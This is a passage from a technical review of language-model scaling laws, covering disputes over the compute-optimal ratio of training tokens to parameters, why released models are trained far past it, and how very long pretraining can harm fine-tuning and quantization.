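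Leaving out the embeddings makes small models look much smaller but barely changes the size of large ones. The same fall in loss is then spread over a wider range of sizes, so loss seems to fall more slowly with size and the estimate of α is too low. A low α implies that the best model size grows faster with compute. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that including the embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. With the refitted β of 0.366, these values of α give model-size exponents of 0.73 and 0.50, the same as Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. The match is probably partly luck, since α and β come from different fits. Porian and colleagues (2024) found that a related choice, including the output layer that turns the network's results into probabilities, had a smaller effect, raising α by 0.08.

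Differences in training text may also explain the disagreement. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute as one between about 1 token per parameter and 21, and notes that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek have suggested this cause. It is less well supported than the other explanations. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their nine-budget method on a collection of web pages and a collection of computer code, and found in both cases that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

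### Errors in the published fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods agreed less closely than they seemed to. The first two implied about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. But Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the third, as published, implied about 70.

The cause was that the fitting program had stopped too early. It minimised the average of the training runs' errors instead of their sum, and the average was so small that the program treated further improvements as negligible. Stopping early also made the published margins of error too narrow. To estimate them, Hoffmann and colleagues had refitted the formula to many random samples of their runs, but each fit stopped close to where it began, so the results were all similar. The resulting range for the exponent a was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such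 precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Their own fit brought the third method into line with the other two, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The standard error on the exponent a was 0.018. Errors in an exponent grow with extrapolation, so over a thousandfold increase in compute, a shift of 0.018 changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters by about 28%.

The mistake would have mattered little in practice. A developer who followed the advice to use 70 tokens per parameter, with a training budget of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would have trained a model of about 41 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. Its loss would have been 0.004 above the minimum for that budget, according to the corrected formula.

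*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that the parameter counts Hoffmann and colleagues reported did not match the dimensions they gave for any of their 50 models, with discrepancies as high as 15.2%. Refitting the formula with three different versions of the counts kept the best ratio near 20 each time.

The study then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would change the result. Multiplying every model's size by the same factor changed the best ratio of data to parameters but left it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters was more serious because it made the ratio rise or fall as compute increased. Leaving out the embeddings causes roughly this error, which supports the parameter-counting explanation for Kaplan and colleagues' result.

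The study concludes that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla rule. That conclusion is reasonable for the original experiment. But the study reanalysed the same training runs, so it can't show whether another team using different text and a different model design would also get 20 tokens per parameter.

### Does better text change the ratio?

Teams working with other text have found different ratios. The most direct comparison comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of how to select web pages for training. It covered 11 data sets, with 53 models trained on each, at budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The best ratio was consistently about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter and did not change noticeably with compute.

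The ratio was about the same for every selection method and for text with no quality filter. The difference from Hoffmann and colleagues therefore can't be explained by the idea that filtered text is richer and a model needs less of it. The cause must be something common to all the experiments, such as the source of the web pages, the tokenizer or the design of the models. The study does not separate their effects.

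The difference between 10 and 20 tokens per parameter also has only a small effect. If the true optimum is 10 and a developer aims for 20, the model will be too small by a factor of about 1.4. By the refitted formula, this is equivalent to losing about 4% of the compute.

Ardalani and colleagues report far larger differences. They made 23 data sets from Common Crawl by filtering pages, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text, and trained over 2,000 models on them. At the budget of Llama 3.1 405B, the best ratio of data to model size varied between data sets by a factor of up to 182. If that is right, no single rule of thumb is much use, and a developer who relied on the wrong one could waste most of a training run.

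There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The largest models in the study had 8 billion parameters and the longest runs used 200 billion tokens, so no run can have used more than about 10²² FLOP. The budget of Llama 3.1 405B is nearly 4,000 times that. Extrapolating that far turns small differences in the fitted exponents into very large differences in the recommended split. For the two data sets in the main comparison whose exponents differ most, the extrapolation alone widens the gap between their recommended splits by a factor of about 19.

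Some of the fitted constants are also implausible. For one data set, the irreducible loss E is 0.05. A perfect model would then typically give the correct next token a probability of 95%, which is far too high for ordinary web pages. The fit has probably counted some irreducible loss in the size and data terms, which determine the split.

Researchers disagree on whether better text should shift the budget towards data or towards model size. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the DeepSeek team found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. In Ardalani and colleagues' experiments, removing offensive pages raised the exponent for data from 0.52 to 0.70, so a developer with cleaner text should put a larger share of any increase in compute into data. A single answer is unlikely because "quality" covers many different changes. For example, removing duplicates makes a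 collection more varied, whereas rewriting pages with a language model may make it more uniform.

### Tokens or bytes?

The ratio also depends on how much text fits into a token. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested this by training nearly 1,000 models that group text into tokens of adjustable length, varying the average from 1 to 12 bytes. One byte holds one ordinary English letter.

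For a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the best amount of English training text was always close to 60 bytes per parameter, regardless of token length. The best number of tokens per parameter therefore varied a lot between tokenizers. It was about 13 with a common tokenizer that averages 4.57 bytes per token, about 10 with one that can put several words into a single token, and about 60 with one that works letter by letter. Another 320 models with conventional tokenizers gave similar results.

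This happens because a model uses about the same amount of compute on each token, however much text the token contains, so longer tokens reduce the compute needed to process the same text. Dividing the saved compute evenly between more text and a larger model turned out to work best. When tokens become twice as long, the best amount of text and the best model size each grow by about 40%. The text now fits into fewer tokens and the model is larger, so the number of tokens per parameter falls by half.

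The ratio of 13 tokens per parameter for the common tokenizer is close to the 10 to 12 from the study of web-page selection. But Limisiewicz and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts, and including them would lower the ratio somewhat.

Measuring data in bytes does not give one best ratio for all languages either. The best ratio for French and Vietnamese was about the same as for English, but for Russian and Hindi it was about 96 bytes per parameter. Russian and Hindi letters take more than one byte each, so each byte carries less information. To isolate this effect, the researchers inserted a meaningless byte after every byte of English text. If only the amount of information mattered, the best ratio should have doubled from 62 to 124, but it rose to 91. The amount of information in the text therefore affects the best ratio, but it is not the only factor.

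### Models with many experts

In a dense model, the parameters that lower the loss also use compute, and the derivation depends on this link. Mixture-of-experts models break it, because a developer can add experts without activating more of them for each token. Extra experts lowered the loss in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments.

In the formula, extra experts shrink the size term without using more training compute. Restoring the balance between the size and data terms then takes fewer active parameters and more data. If experts reduced the size term by a quarter and left the exponents unchanged, the best split for 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP would move from 81 billion parameters and 1.48 trillion tokens to 54 billion active parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens. The ratio would rise from 18 tokens per parameter to 41 per active parameter, but the number of tokens per total parameter might well fall.

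It is harder to establish how much experts reduce the size term. In an early study of scaling laws for these models, Clark and colleagues (2022) found that extra experts helped less as models grew. But they trained all their models on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that this made them underestimate the benefit. The 20-token rule comes from dense models, so applying it to the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model probably exaggerates how far past compute-optimal that model is.

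## Are current models trained past the compute-optimal point, and why?

Most recent open-weight models are trained on far more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio of about 20, so they are over-trained in the technical sense. The largest mixture-of-experts models are harder to classify because they are heavily over-trained if only active parameters are counted, but close to optimal if all parameters are.

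Developers train models past the compute-optimal point mainly because running a model also takes compute. A smaller model takes less compute to run, and training it on more text can make up for its size. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how many tokens the model processes after training.

### Tokens per parameter in released models

Epoch AI publishes a table of open-weight models, with their sizes and training token counts, that runs to July 2025. Several developers have disclosed both numbers for newer models. *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe large Chinese models, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small general-purpose one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers a family of six models, three of which are in the table below.

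| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | all | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
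| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 713 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,462 | 113 |
| Mellum 2 | 2026 | 12 billion | 2.5 billion | 10.6 trillion | 4,240 | 883 |
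| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 376 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 40 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 2026 | 36.2 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4,700 | 606 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32.2 billion | all | 21.9 trillion | 680 | 680 |

Every dense model since Chinchilla in the table was trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, though Llama 3.1 405B is at only about twice that ratio. The parameter counts for GLM-5 and K2-Horizon leave out embeddings.

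The ratio of training tokens to parameters has risen even among models of similar size. In Epoch AI's table, Alibaba's Qwen models with about 72 billion parameters went from 42 tokens per parameter in November 2023 to 96 in June 2024 and 248 in September 2024. Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 had 22, and its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, released fourteen months later, had 214.

The highest ratios of training tokens to parameters belong to small models, partly because developers often train a whole family of models on the same collection of text. The K2-Horizon team used the same 21.9 trillion tokens for four models, so the ratio runs from 680 for the 32-billion-parameter model to about 5,800 for the smallest. Alibaba trained even its 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. These ratios are therefore poor evidence of what developers consider best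 for a model of a given size.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in downloadable models grew 3.1-fold per year from 2022 to August 2025. By then, recent models had roughly 400 training tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of this growth came from the switch to mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on slightly less text than Llama 3.1 405B, but its ratio is ten times higher because it activates so few of its parameters.

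If the trend had continued for another year, typical models would have reached about 1,200 tokens per active parameter by mid-2026. The three largest 2026 models in the table are well below that, at 640 to 713, while the smaller mixture-of-experts models are far above it. These are too few models to show that the trend has slowed, but the ratio for the largest ones seems to be growing more slowly than the 3.1-fold rate.

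Comparisons between developers are also approximate because their tokens differ in length. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with a strong Korean focus, counts 12.5 trillion training tokens using the developer's own tokenizer, which can merge several words into one token. With any of the other tokenizers it compares, the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens, raising the model's ratio of tokens to parameters by at least a fifth.

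This evidence doesn't cover the leading closed models, because their developers don't publish parameter or token counts. Some open-weight releases are also becoming less informative. Google reported 14 trillion training tokens for its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but the description of training data in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists web documents, code, images and audio without a token count. The claim that current models are over-trained therefore rests on open-weight models. Closed models with many users probably follow the same pattern, since their developers have the same reason to keep them small, but outsiders can't check.

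### Which parameters should count?

A mixture-of-experts model can be trained past the compute-optimal point if we count only its active parameters, but not if we count all of them. Kimi K2's ratio of training tokens to active parameters is 24 times the recommended ratio, while its ratio of training tokens to total parameters is below the recommended ratio.

Inactive experts lower a model's loss without adding to its training compute, so the right count depends on how much they help.

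If the inactive experts contributed nothing, the model would be no better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, and the rule of 20 should apply to the active count. If expert parameters were as useful as always-active ones, the size term would depend on the total count instead. The best split between model size and data balances the size term against the data term, so the rule would apply to the total, as long as the developer kept the proportion of active parameters fixed.

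Real models should fall between these two cases. By this reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 1.1 to 20 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 1 to 34 times as many. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The rule would recommend 2.1 trillion training tokens based on its active parameters and 56 trillion based on its total, a wider gap in absolute terms than for either DeepSeek model. The higher figure is more text than any model in the table was trained on.

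*K2-Horizon* offers some evidence on where in the range a model falls. The team trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion, of which 4.7 billion are active, on the same dataset. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the dense model's training compute. Its loss stayed close to the dense model's throughout pretraining, and it finished only 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points behind on four standard benchmarks.

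The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that a dense model with 4.7 billion parameters would have had a loss about 0.10 higher than the 32-billion-parameter model on the same text. That difference is more than twice the reduction in loss that Llama 3 8B would get from ten times as much data. The inactive experts therefore seem to have provided much of the benefit of ordinary parameters, which favours counting total parameters.

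However, the sparse model in this comparison also had a new attention mechanism that the dense one lacked, which may account for part of its performance. It also had only about eight total parameters for each active one, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33. The total count may overstate the effective size of models as sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

For smaller mixture-of-experts models, it hardly matters whether we count total or active parameters. Mellum 2 and K2-Horizon 36B-A4B were trained on hundreds of tokens per total parameter and thousands per active one, so both are clearly past the compute-optimal point.

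### Counting the cost of use

The Chinchilla rule finds the lowest loss for a given training budget, which suits a developer who trains a model and then never runs it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead fixed the loss and looked for the cheapest way to both train a model to that loss and run it for its users. The total compute is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

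where T is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime, including both their prompts and its answers. A smaller N lowers the cost of every training token and every served token. But D has to rise to keep the loss the same, and it rises faster and faster as the model shrinks.

At the cheapest combination, making the model slightly smaller saves exactly as much compute as the extra training text costs. Minimising the total while holding the loss formula constant gives

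α × (A/N^α) = (1 + T/(3D)) × β × (B/D^β)

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and this is the Chinchilla condition from the previous section, under which the size and data terms are about equal. If the model serves three times as many tokens as it was trained on, T/(3D) is 1, so the size term should be about twice the data term, which means a smaller model trained on more text. The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters keeps rising with T, without an upper limit.

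The condition has no simple solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically. To match a compute-optimal model with 7 billion parameters and serve 100 billion tokens, the best choice was only slightly different, with 6 billion parameters and 18% more training text. To match a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice was 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the text, which cut total compute by 28%. These figures use Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants and would shift somewhat with the refitted ones.

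The method assumes that the developer can predict demand before training and that demand depends only on quality. Sardana and colleagues note that a smaller model may attract more use because it responds faster. They also measure quality by pretraining loss, so the calculation omits any effect of long pretraining on later fine-tuning.

### When does the extra training pay off?

By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model with about 34 billion parameters and 0.64 trillion training tokens would reach the same loss as Llama 3 8B. Training it would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train Llama 3 8B, about 5.9 × 10²³ more than it needed to reach that loss.

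The smaller model needs 16 billion operations per token and the larger one about 67.5 billion, so the smaller model saves roughly 51.5 billion operations on every token it processes. Dividing the extra training compute by this saving gives a break-even point of about 11.4 trillion served tokens.

However, breaking even with the 34-billion-parameter model does not make the 8-billion-parameter model the best choice. The table compares five models that the formula predicts would reach the same loss. Its last three columns are in units of 10²³ FLOP.

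| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total after serving 11.4 trillion tokens | Total after serving 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.64 trillion | 19 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 68.8 |
| 20 billion | 1.2 trillion | 61 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 41.5 |
| 12 billion | 3.4 trillion | 283 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 26.4 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 23.2 |
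| 7 billion | 34 trillion | 4,900 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 28.4 |

At 11.4 trillion served tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model would use little more than half as much compute, for training and serving combined, as either the 8-billion or the 34-billion-parameter model. Shrinking the model from 34 to 20 billion parameters adds only 13% to the training compute, but going from 12 to 8 billion nearly triples it, and the smaller model would have to serve about 59 trillion tokens to save that much compute. By the condition above, Llama 3 8B's split between parameters and training tokens would minimize total compute only if the model served about 190 trillion tokens.

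A service that processes 10 billion tokens a day would take about three years to reach the 11.4 trillion tokens, while one that processes a trillion a day would take less than two weeks. Tokens that a model generates during its own reinforcement learning also count, so part of the saving can come before release. For an open-weight model, most of the saving goes to whoever runs it. Meta paid for the extra training of Llama 3 8B but saves only on its own use of the model, plus any benefit it gets from making the model more attractive to others.

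Whether a given amount of over-training makes sense therefore depends on how much people use the model. Training a model on 1,875 tokens per parameter wastes most of the compute if few people run it, because a larger model could have reached the same loss with much less training compute.

These calculations all extrapolate the refitted formula far beyond the training runs behind it, so the break-even point is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

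### Very long runs on small models

The lifetime-cost argument only works if small models keep learning from very large amounts of text. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling as the ratio rose, and so did the average error on a broad set of benchmarks. But only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. The larger ones stopped at 1,000 or earlier, below the ratio of Llama 3 8B.

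*K2-Horizon* extends this evidence to larger models. It divides each model's loss by its final loss and finds that four models followed nearly the same curve over 21.9 trillion tokens. They included a dense model trained on 5,800 tokens per parameter and a larger one trained on 680. If the smaller model had stopped learning early, its curve should have flattened sooner. The check is fairly coarse, though, because late gains are such a small part of the total loss that a modest slowdown would be hard to see.

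A model may be too small for any amount of text to make up for its size. In a 2023 analysis, De Vries suggested that a model with less than about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model. Sardana and colleagues found no sign of such a limit in their runs, but the loss formula implies a lower one. In the example above, it is about 4.9 billion parameters, or 15% of the compute-optimal size. Below that, the size term alone would keep the loss too high, even with unlimited text.

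Small models trained on many tokens per parameter learned more slowly than ordinary scaling laws predict. Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula first to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, then to all their runs. For a model of any given size, the first fit predicts that going from 20 billion to a trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.5, while the second predicts about 0.3. Both numbers are rough because the published exponents are rounded. Even the second fit matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model poorly.

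With the constants from the fit to all the runs, Llama 3 8B matches a compute-optimal model of about 74 billion parameters, and the break-even point for over-training falls to about 5 trillion served tokens. It falls even though extra text helps less in this fit, because extra parameters also help less. The fit is hard to trust here because it puts the compute-optimal ratio at only about 2 tokens per parameter, far below what direct experiments have found. Still, the result suggests that the 11.4 trillion in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

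### Operations, money and memory

Counting operations understates the cost of inference. During training, a chip processes many tokens at once and typically reaches 40–60% of its maximum speed. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues cite cases where the chip reaches only about 1% of its maximum speed. Reading a prompt is nearly as efficient as training, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together.

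They repeated their analysis, assuming 50% utilisation for training and processing prompts and 1% for generating answers. They also assumed that requests averaged 70 prompt tokens and 215 answer tokens, and that inference used cheaper chips and lower-precision arithmetic. For 2 trillion served tokens, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters used only 1.3% more operations than the equal-quality model that needed the fewest, but it cost 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality.

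With the same utilisation figures and mix of prompts and answers, an average inference operation takes about 38 times as much chip time as a training operation. Llama 3 8B would then break even with the 34-billion-parameter model after about 0.3 trillion served tokens instead of 11.4 trillion. But the 1% utilisation for answers is low because it comes from processing few requests at a time. A busy service can process many together, and if that raised utilisation for answers to 10%, the break-even point would be about 3 trillion tokens. Lower-precision arithmetic and cheaper chips would raise it further.

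Sometimes the device limits how large the model can be. The files for K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model take up 70 gigabytes, compared with 18 for the 7-billion version and 2.2 for the smallest, which the team designed for phones. A phone can't run the 32-billion-parameter model, no matter how little it cost to train. Once the size is fixed, more or better training is the only way to improve the model, and the compute-optimal ratio is of little use. The team trained the phone model on 5 trillion tokens, or about 5,700 per parameter.

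A mixture-of-experts model saves compute but not memory, because all its experts have to be available even though each token uses only a few. The design therefore suits large services better than phones. Mellum 2 is a compromise between the two. Its developers chose 12 billion parameters, with 2.5 billion active for each token, so that it would run efficiently on ordinary graphics processors.

### Models that try more than once

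Sardana and colleagues assume that a model answers each request once. Developers can also have a model attempt a hard problem many times and keep an answer that works. A smaller model can make more attempts than a larger one with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues account for these repeated attempts with Train-to-Test scaling laws, which they use to choose the model size N, the training tokens D and the number of attempts k together.

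They set two limits, one on training compute (6ND) and one on the compute for each token of output (2Nk). Their measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten attempts.

Their first version of the law adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

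L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average negative logarithm of pass@k on a set of tasks, rather than the loss on ordinary text. G and γ are constants that describe how much extra attempts help. With an inference limit of C_inf, the model can make k = C_inf/(2N) attempts, so the last term becomes G × (2N/C_inf)^γ, which grows with N. A larger model does better on each attempt but makes fewer attempts, which offsets some of its advantage. The best model size is therefore smaller than in the Chinchilla formula, and the training compute this frees up is used to train on more text.

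The second version predicts the success rate directly. Roberts and colleagues model how success rates vary between questions, because putting a model's average accuracy into the pass@k formula gives the wrong result when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on one question and never on another. Its average accuracy is 10%, for which the formula gives a 65% success rate with ten attempts. But the model would solve the first question 89% of the time and the second never, for an average of 45%.

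They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and tested the models on eight simple tasks. Of the models, 85 came from Porian and colleagues' earlier study of compute-optimal training, and Roberts and colleagues trained the other 21, which were over-trained. Under both versions, the optimal models are much smaller and more over-trained than under the Chinchilla rule, and the difference is larger for the second version. The forecasts run up to a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 390,000 times the largest budget in the experiments, so the exact ratios for large models deserve little confidence.

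They checked the laws by fitting them to the 85 earlier models alone and predicting the results of the 21 over-trained ones. The first version's predictions were off by 2.8% on average and the second's by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. They then compared the best over-trained model with the best model by the ordinary compute-optimal standard, with training and inference compute the same for both. The over-trained model did better on all eight tasks. The table gives some of the results, with model sizes in brackets.

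| Task | Best over-trained model | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.2% (611 million) |
| SciQ after fine-tuning | 66.8% (84 million) | 57.6% (347 million) |
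| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy after fine-tuning | 8.2% (37 million) | 3.4% (455 million) |

The 37-million-parameter model could make 27 attempts for every one by the 901-million-parameter model. The training budget implies that the smaller model had about 3,100 tokens per parameter. The larger model had only about 5, well below the usual 20, so some of these comparisons are between an over-trained model and an under-trained one. That may exaggerate the benefit of training far past 20 tokens per parameter.

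Over-trained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on the three tasks Roberts and colleagues tested, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower. They attribute this to over-trained models being harder to fine-tune, as Springer and colleagues reported. On SciQ, the over-trained model's relative lead also shrank a lot, though both models scored well above the 1.2% and 0.2% they had scored before fine-tuning.

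The main weakness of the argument is that pass@k counts a problem as solved if any one attempt is correct. This makes sense for programming problems with automatic tests or for proofs that software can check. For medical advice or an essay, someone has to pick the right answer out of 27, so a model that is right only once in 27 attempts is not much use. The experiments also cover only models with fewer than a billion parameters, which fail at most tasks that people would pay for.

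*DeepSeek-V4* compares two models, Flash and Pro, at a much larger scale, but with longer reasoning instead of repeated attempts. Flash has about a quarter of Pro's active parameters and was trained on nearly the same amount of text. With longer reasoning, Flash performed about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks but remained behind on knowledge tests and the most complex tool-use tasks. Extra compute at inference can make up for a smaller model on problems that more reasoning can solve, but it doesn't supply facts the model never learned.

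## Can more pretraining make the finished model worse?

Small models can lose the gains from very long pretraining when developers fine-tune them or compress them to save memory. They sometimes end up worse than the same models with less pretraining, which makes them over-trained in the harmful sense. Much of this damage seems to come from how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining, and less of it from the amount of text. The evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle whether frontier models have the same problem.

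### Fine-tuning snapshots of OLMo

Springer and colleagues studied how the length of pretraining affects a finished model. They chose OLMo-1B and two models with 7 billion parameters, a larger OLMo and Amber, because the developers had published snapshots from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned the snapshots either to follow instructions or to work with images, and picked the learning rate that gave each snapshot its best result on the new task.

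After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, an instruction data set of conversations with an AI assistant, the OLMo-1B snapshot at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the snapshot at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Overall, it had fallen back to the level of the snapshot at 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining had brought no lasting benefit. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter.

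When models were fine-tuned on images, longer pretraining kept raising scores on image tasks but lowered scores on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. Longer pretraining can therefore help with the task a developer fine-tunes for and still damage abilities that the fine-tuning data don't exercise.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. If decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has shown, the model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the point where OLMo-1B began to decline, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3 8B.

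Springer and colleagues also point out a flaw in the comparison. All the OLMo-1B snapshots came from a single run, and the learning rate fell during that run. The snapshot at 3 trillion tokens had therefore seen more text than the one at 2.3 trillion, and it came from a later stage of the schedule, when the updates were smaller. Either difference could explain the result.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small disturbances alter training, found that longer pretraining could make OLMo snapshots less stable when fine-tuned on maths, so that a slight disturbance early on led to a quite different final model. The same happened with MultiBERT, an older family of language models, but longer pretraining made small vision models more stable. The OLMo result has the same flaw, because a later snapshot again differs in learning rate as well as data.

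### Small models trained from scratch

Springer and colleagues dealt with the flaw by training their own models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run, so each model completed its schedule. The 30-million-parameter model, which they describe in most detail, reached about 4,300 tokens per parameter.

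The researchers first added random noise to the parameters of each finished model and measured how much worse it became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did steadily more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

The final model can still improve despite progressive sensitivity, because longer pretraining also improves the base model. Suppose doubling the data lowers the base model's loss by 0.05 and increases the damage from noise by 0.02. The noisy model still improves. If the next doubling lowers the base loss by 0.04 and increases the damage by 0.05, the noisy model gets worse. Its loss therefore falls at first and then rises as pretraining gets longer. With more noise, the turning point came after less data.

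Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shape. Springer and colleagues then chose the best learning rate for each model, which is closer to what developers do. After fine-tuning on four of six data sets, the models with the longest pretraining were still worse at predicting web text than models with less pretraining. On two of the six data sets, both for classification tasks, long pretraining eventually also hurt performance on the new task.

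Whether longer pretraining makes the finished model worse depends on how the best fine-tuning learning rate changes with pretraining length. A lower rate moves the parameters less, which protects what the model already knows but can leave it worse at the new task. Longer pretraining also makes the model more sensitive to parameter changes. This does no harm if the best rate falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer, but if the rate hardly falls, both old and new abilities suffer.

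Springer and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a much simpler system, a two-layer network that performs only linear operations. Such a network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes σ² from the error. But once the network has learned the pattern, noise in the parameters disturbs it, which adds at least

2 × d × γ² × σ

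to the error, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. Learning the pattern makes the noisy network worse if σ is less than 2dγ². Since each new pattern is weaker than the last, everything the network learns after that point does more harm than good.

The proof gives a similar result for fine-tuning. If the new task is different enough from the old one, and nothing limits how far the parameters can move, longer pretraining eventually makes the fine-tuned network worse at the old task. Penalising large movements delays this, but the network then learns the new task less well. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof shows a way that long pretraining could do harm, but not that this happens in practice.

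### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Developers often quantize a finished model, which means storing each parameter at lower precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to 4. It also rounds every parameter to the nearest value the shorter format can represent, which disturbs the model much as noise would.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the damage in models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They found that quantization adds roughly this much to the loss:

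δ = k × (D^u / N^v) × e^(−b/w)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, b the number of bits per parameter after quantization, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The exponents u and v are similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor.

In a quantized model, more text therefore has two opposite effects. It reduces the data term of the Chinchilla formula, B/D^β, and increases δ. The two effects cancel when

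u × δ = β × (B/D^β)

and beyond that point more text makes the quantized model worse. For Llama 3 8B, the refitted formula puts the data term at 0.032. If the damage grew as the square root of the data (a value of u chosen only for illustration), a δ of 0.023 would be enough to cancel any gain from further text. After such a long run there is so little left to gain that even slight damage can outweigh it.

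Kumar and colleagues found that loss after severe quantization rose with more data in the smallest of their models. They measured loss but not benchmark scores, and they describe the trends as suggestive because the models were small. They also found that training at lower precision from the start reduces the damage, because the model learns to work with rounded parameters.

### Is it the data or the learning rate?

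Kumar and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which reduces it gradually over most of the run. Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and reduce it only at the end. During the constant phase, researchers can see the effect of more text by itself, because the amount of data grows while the learning rate stays the same.

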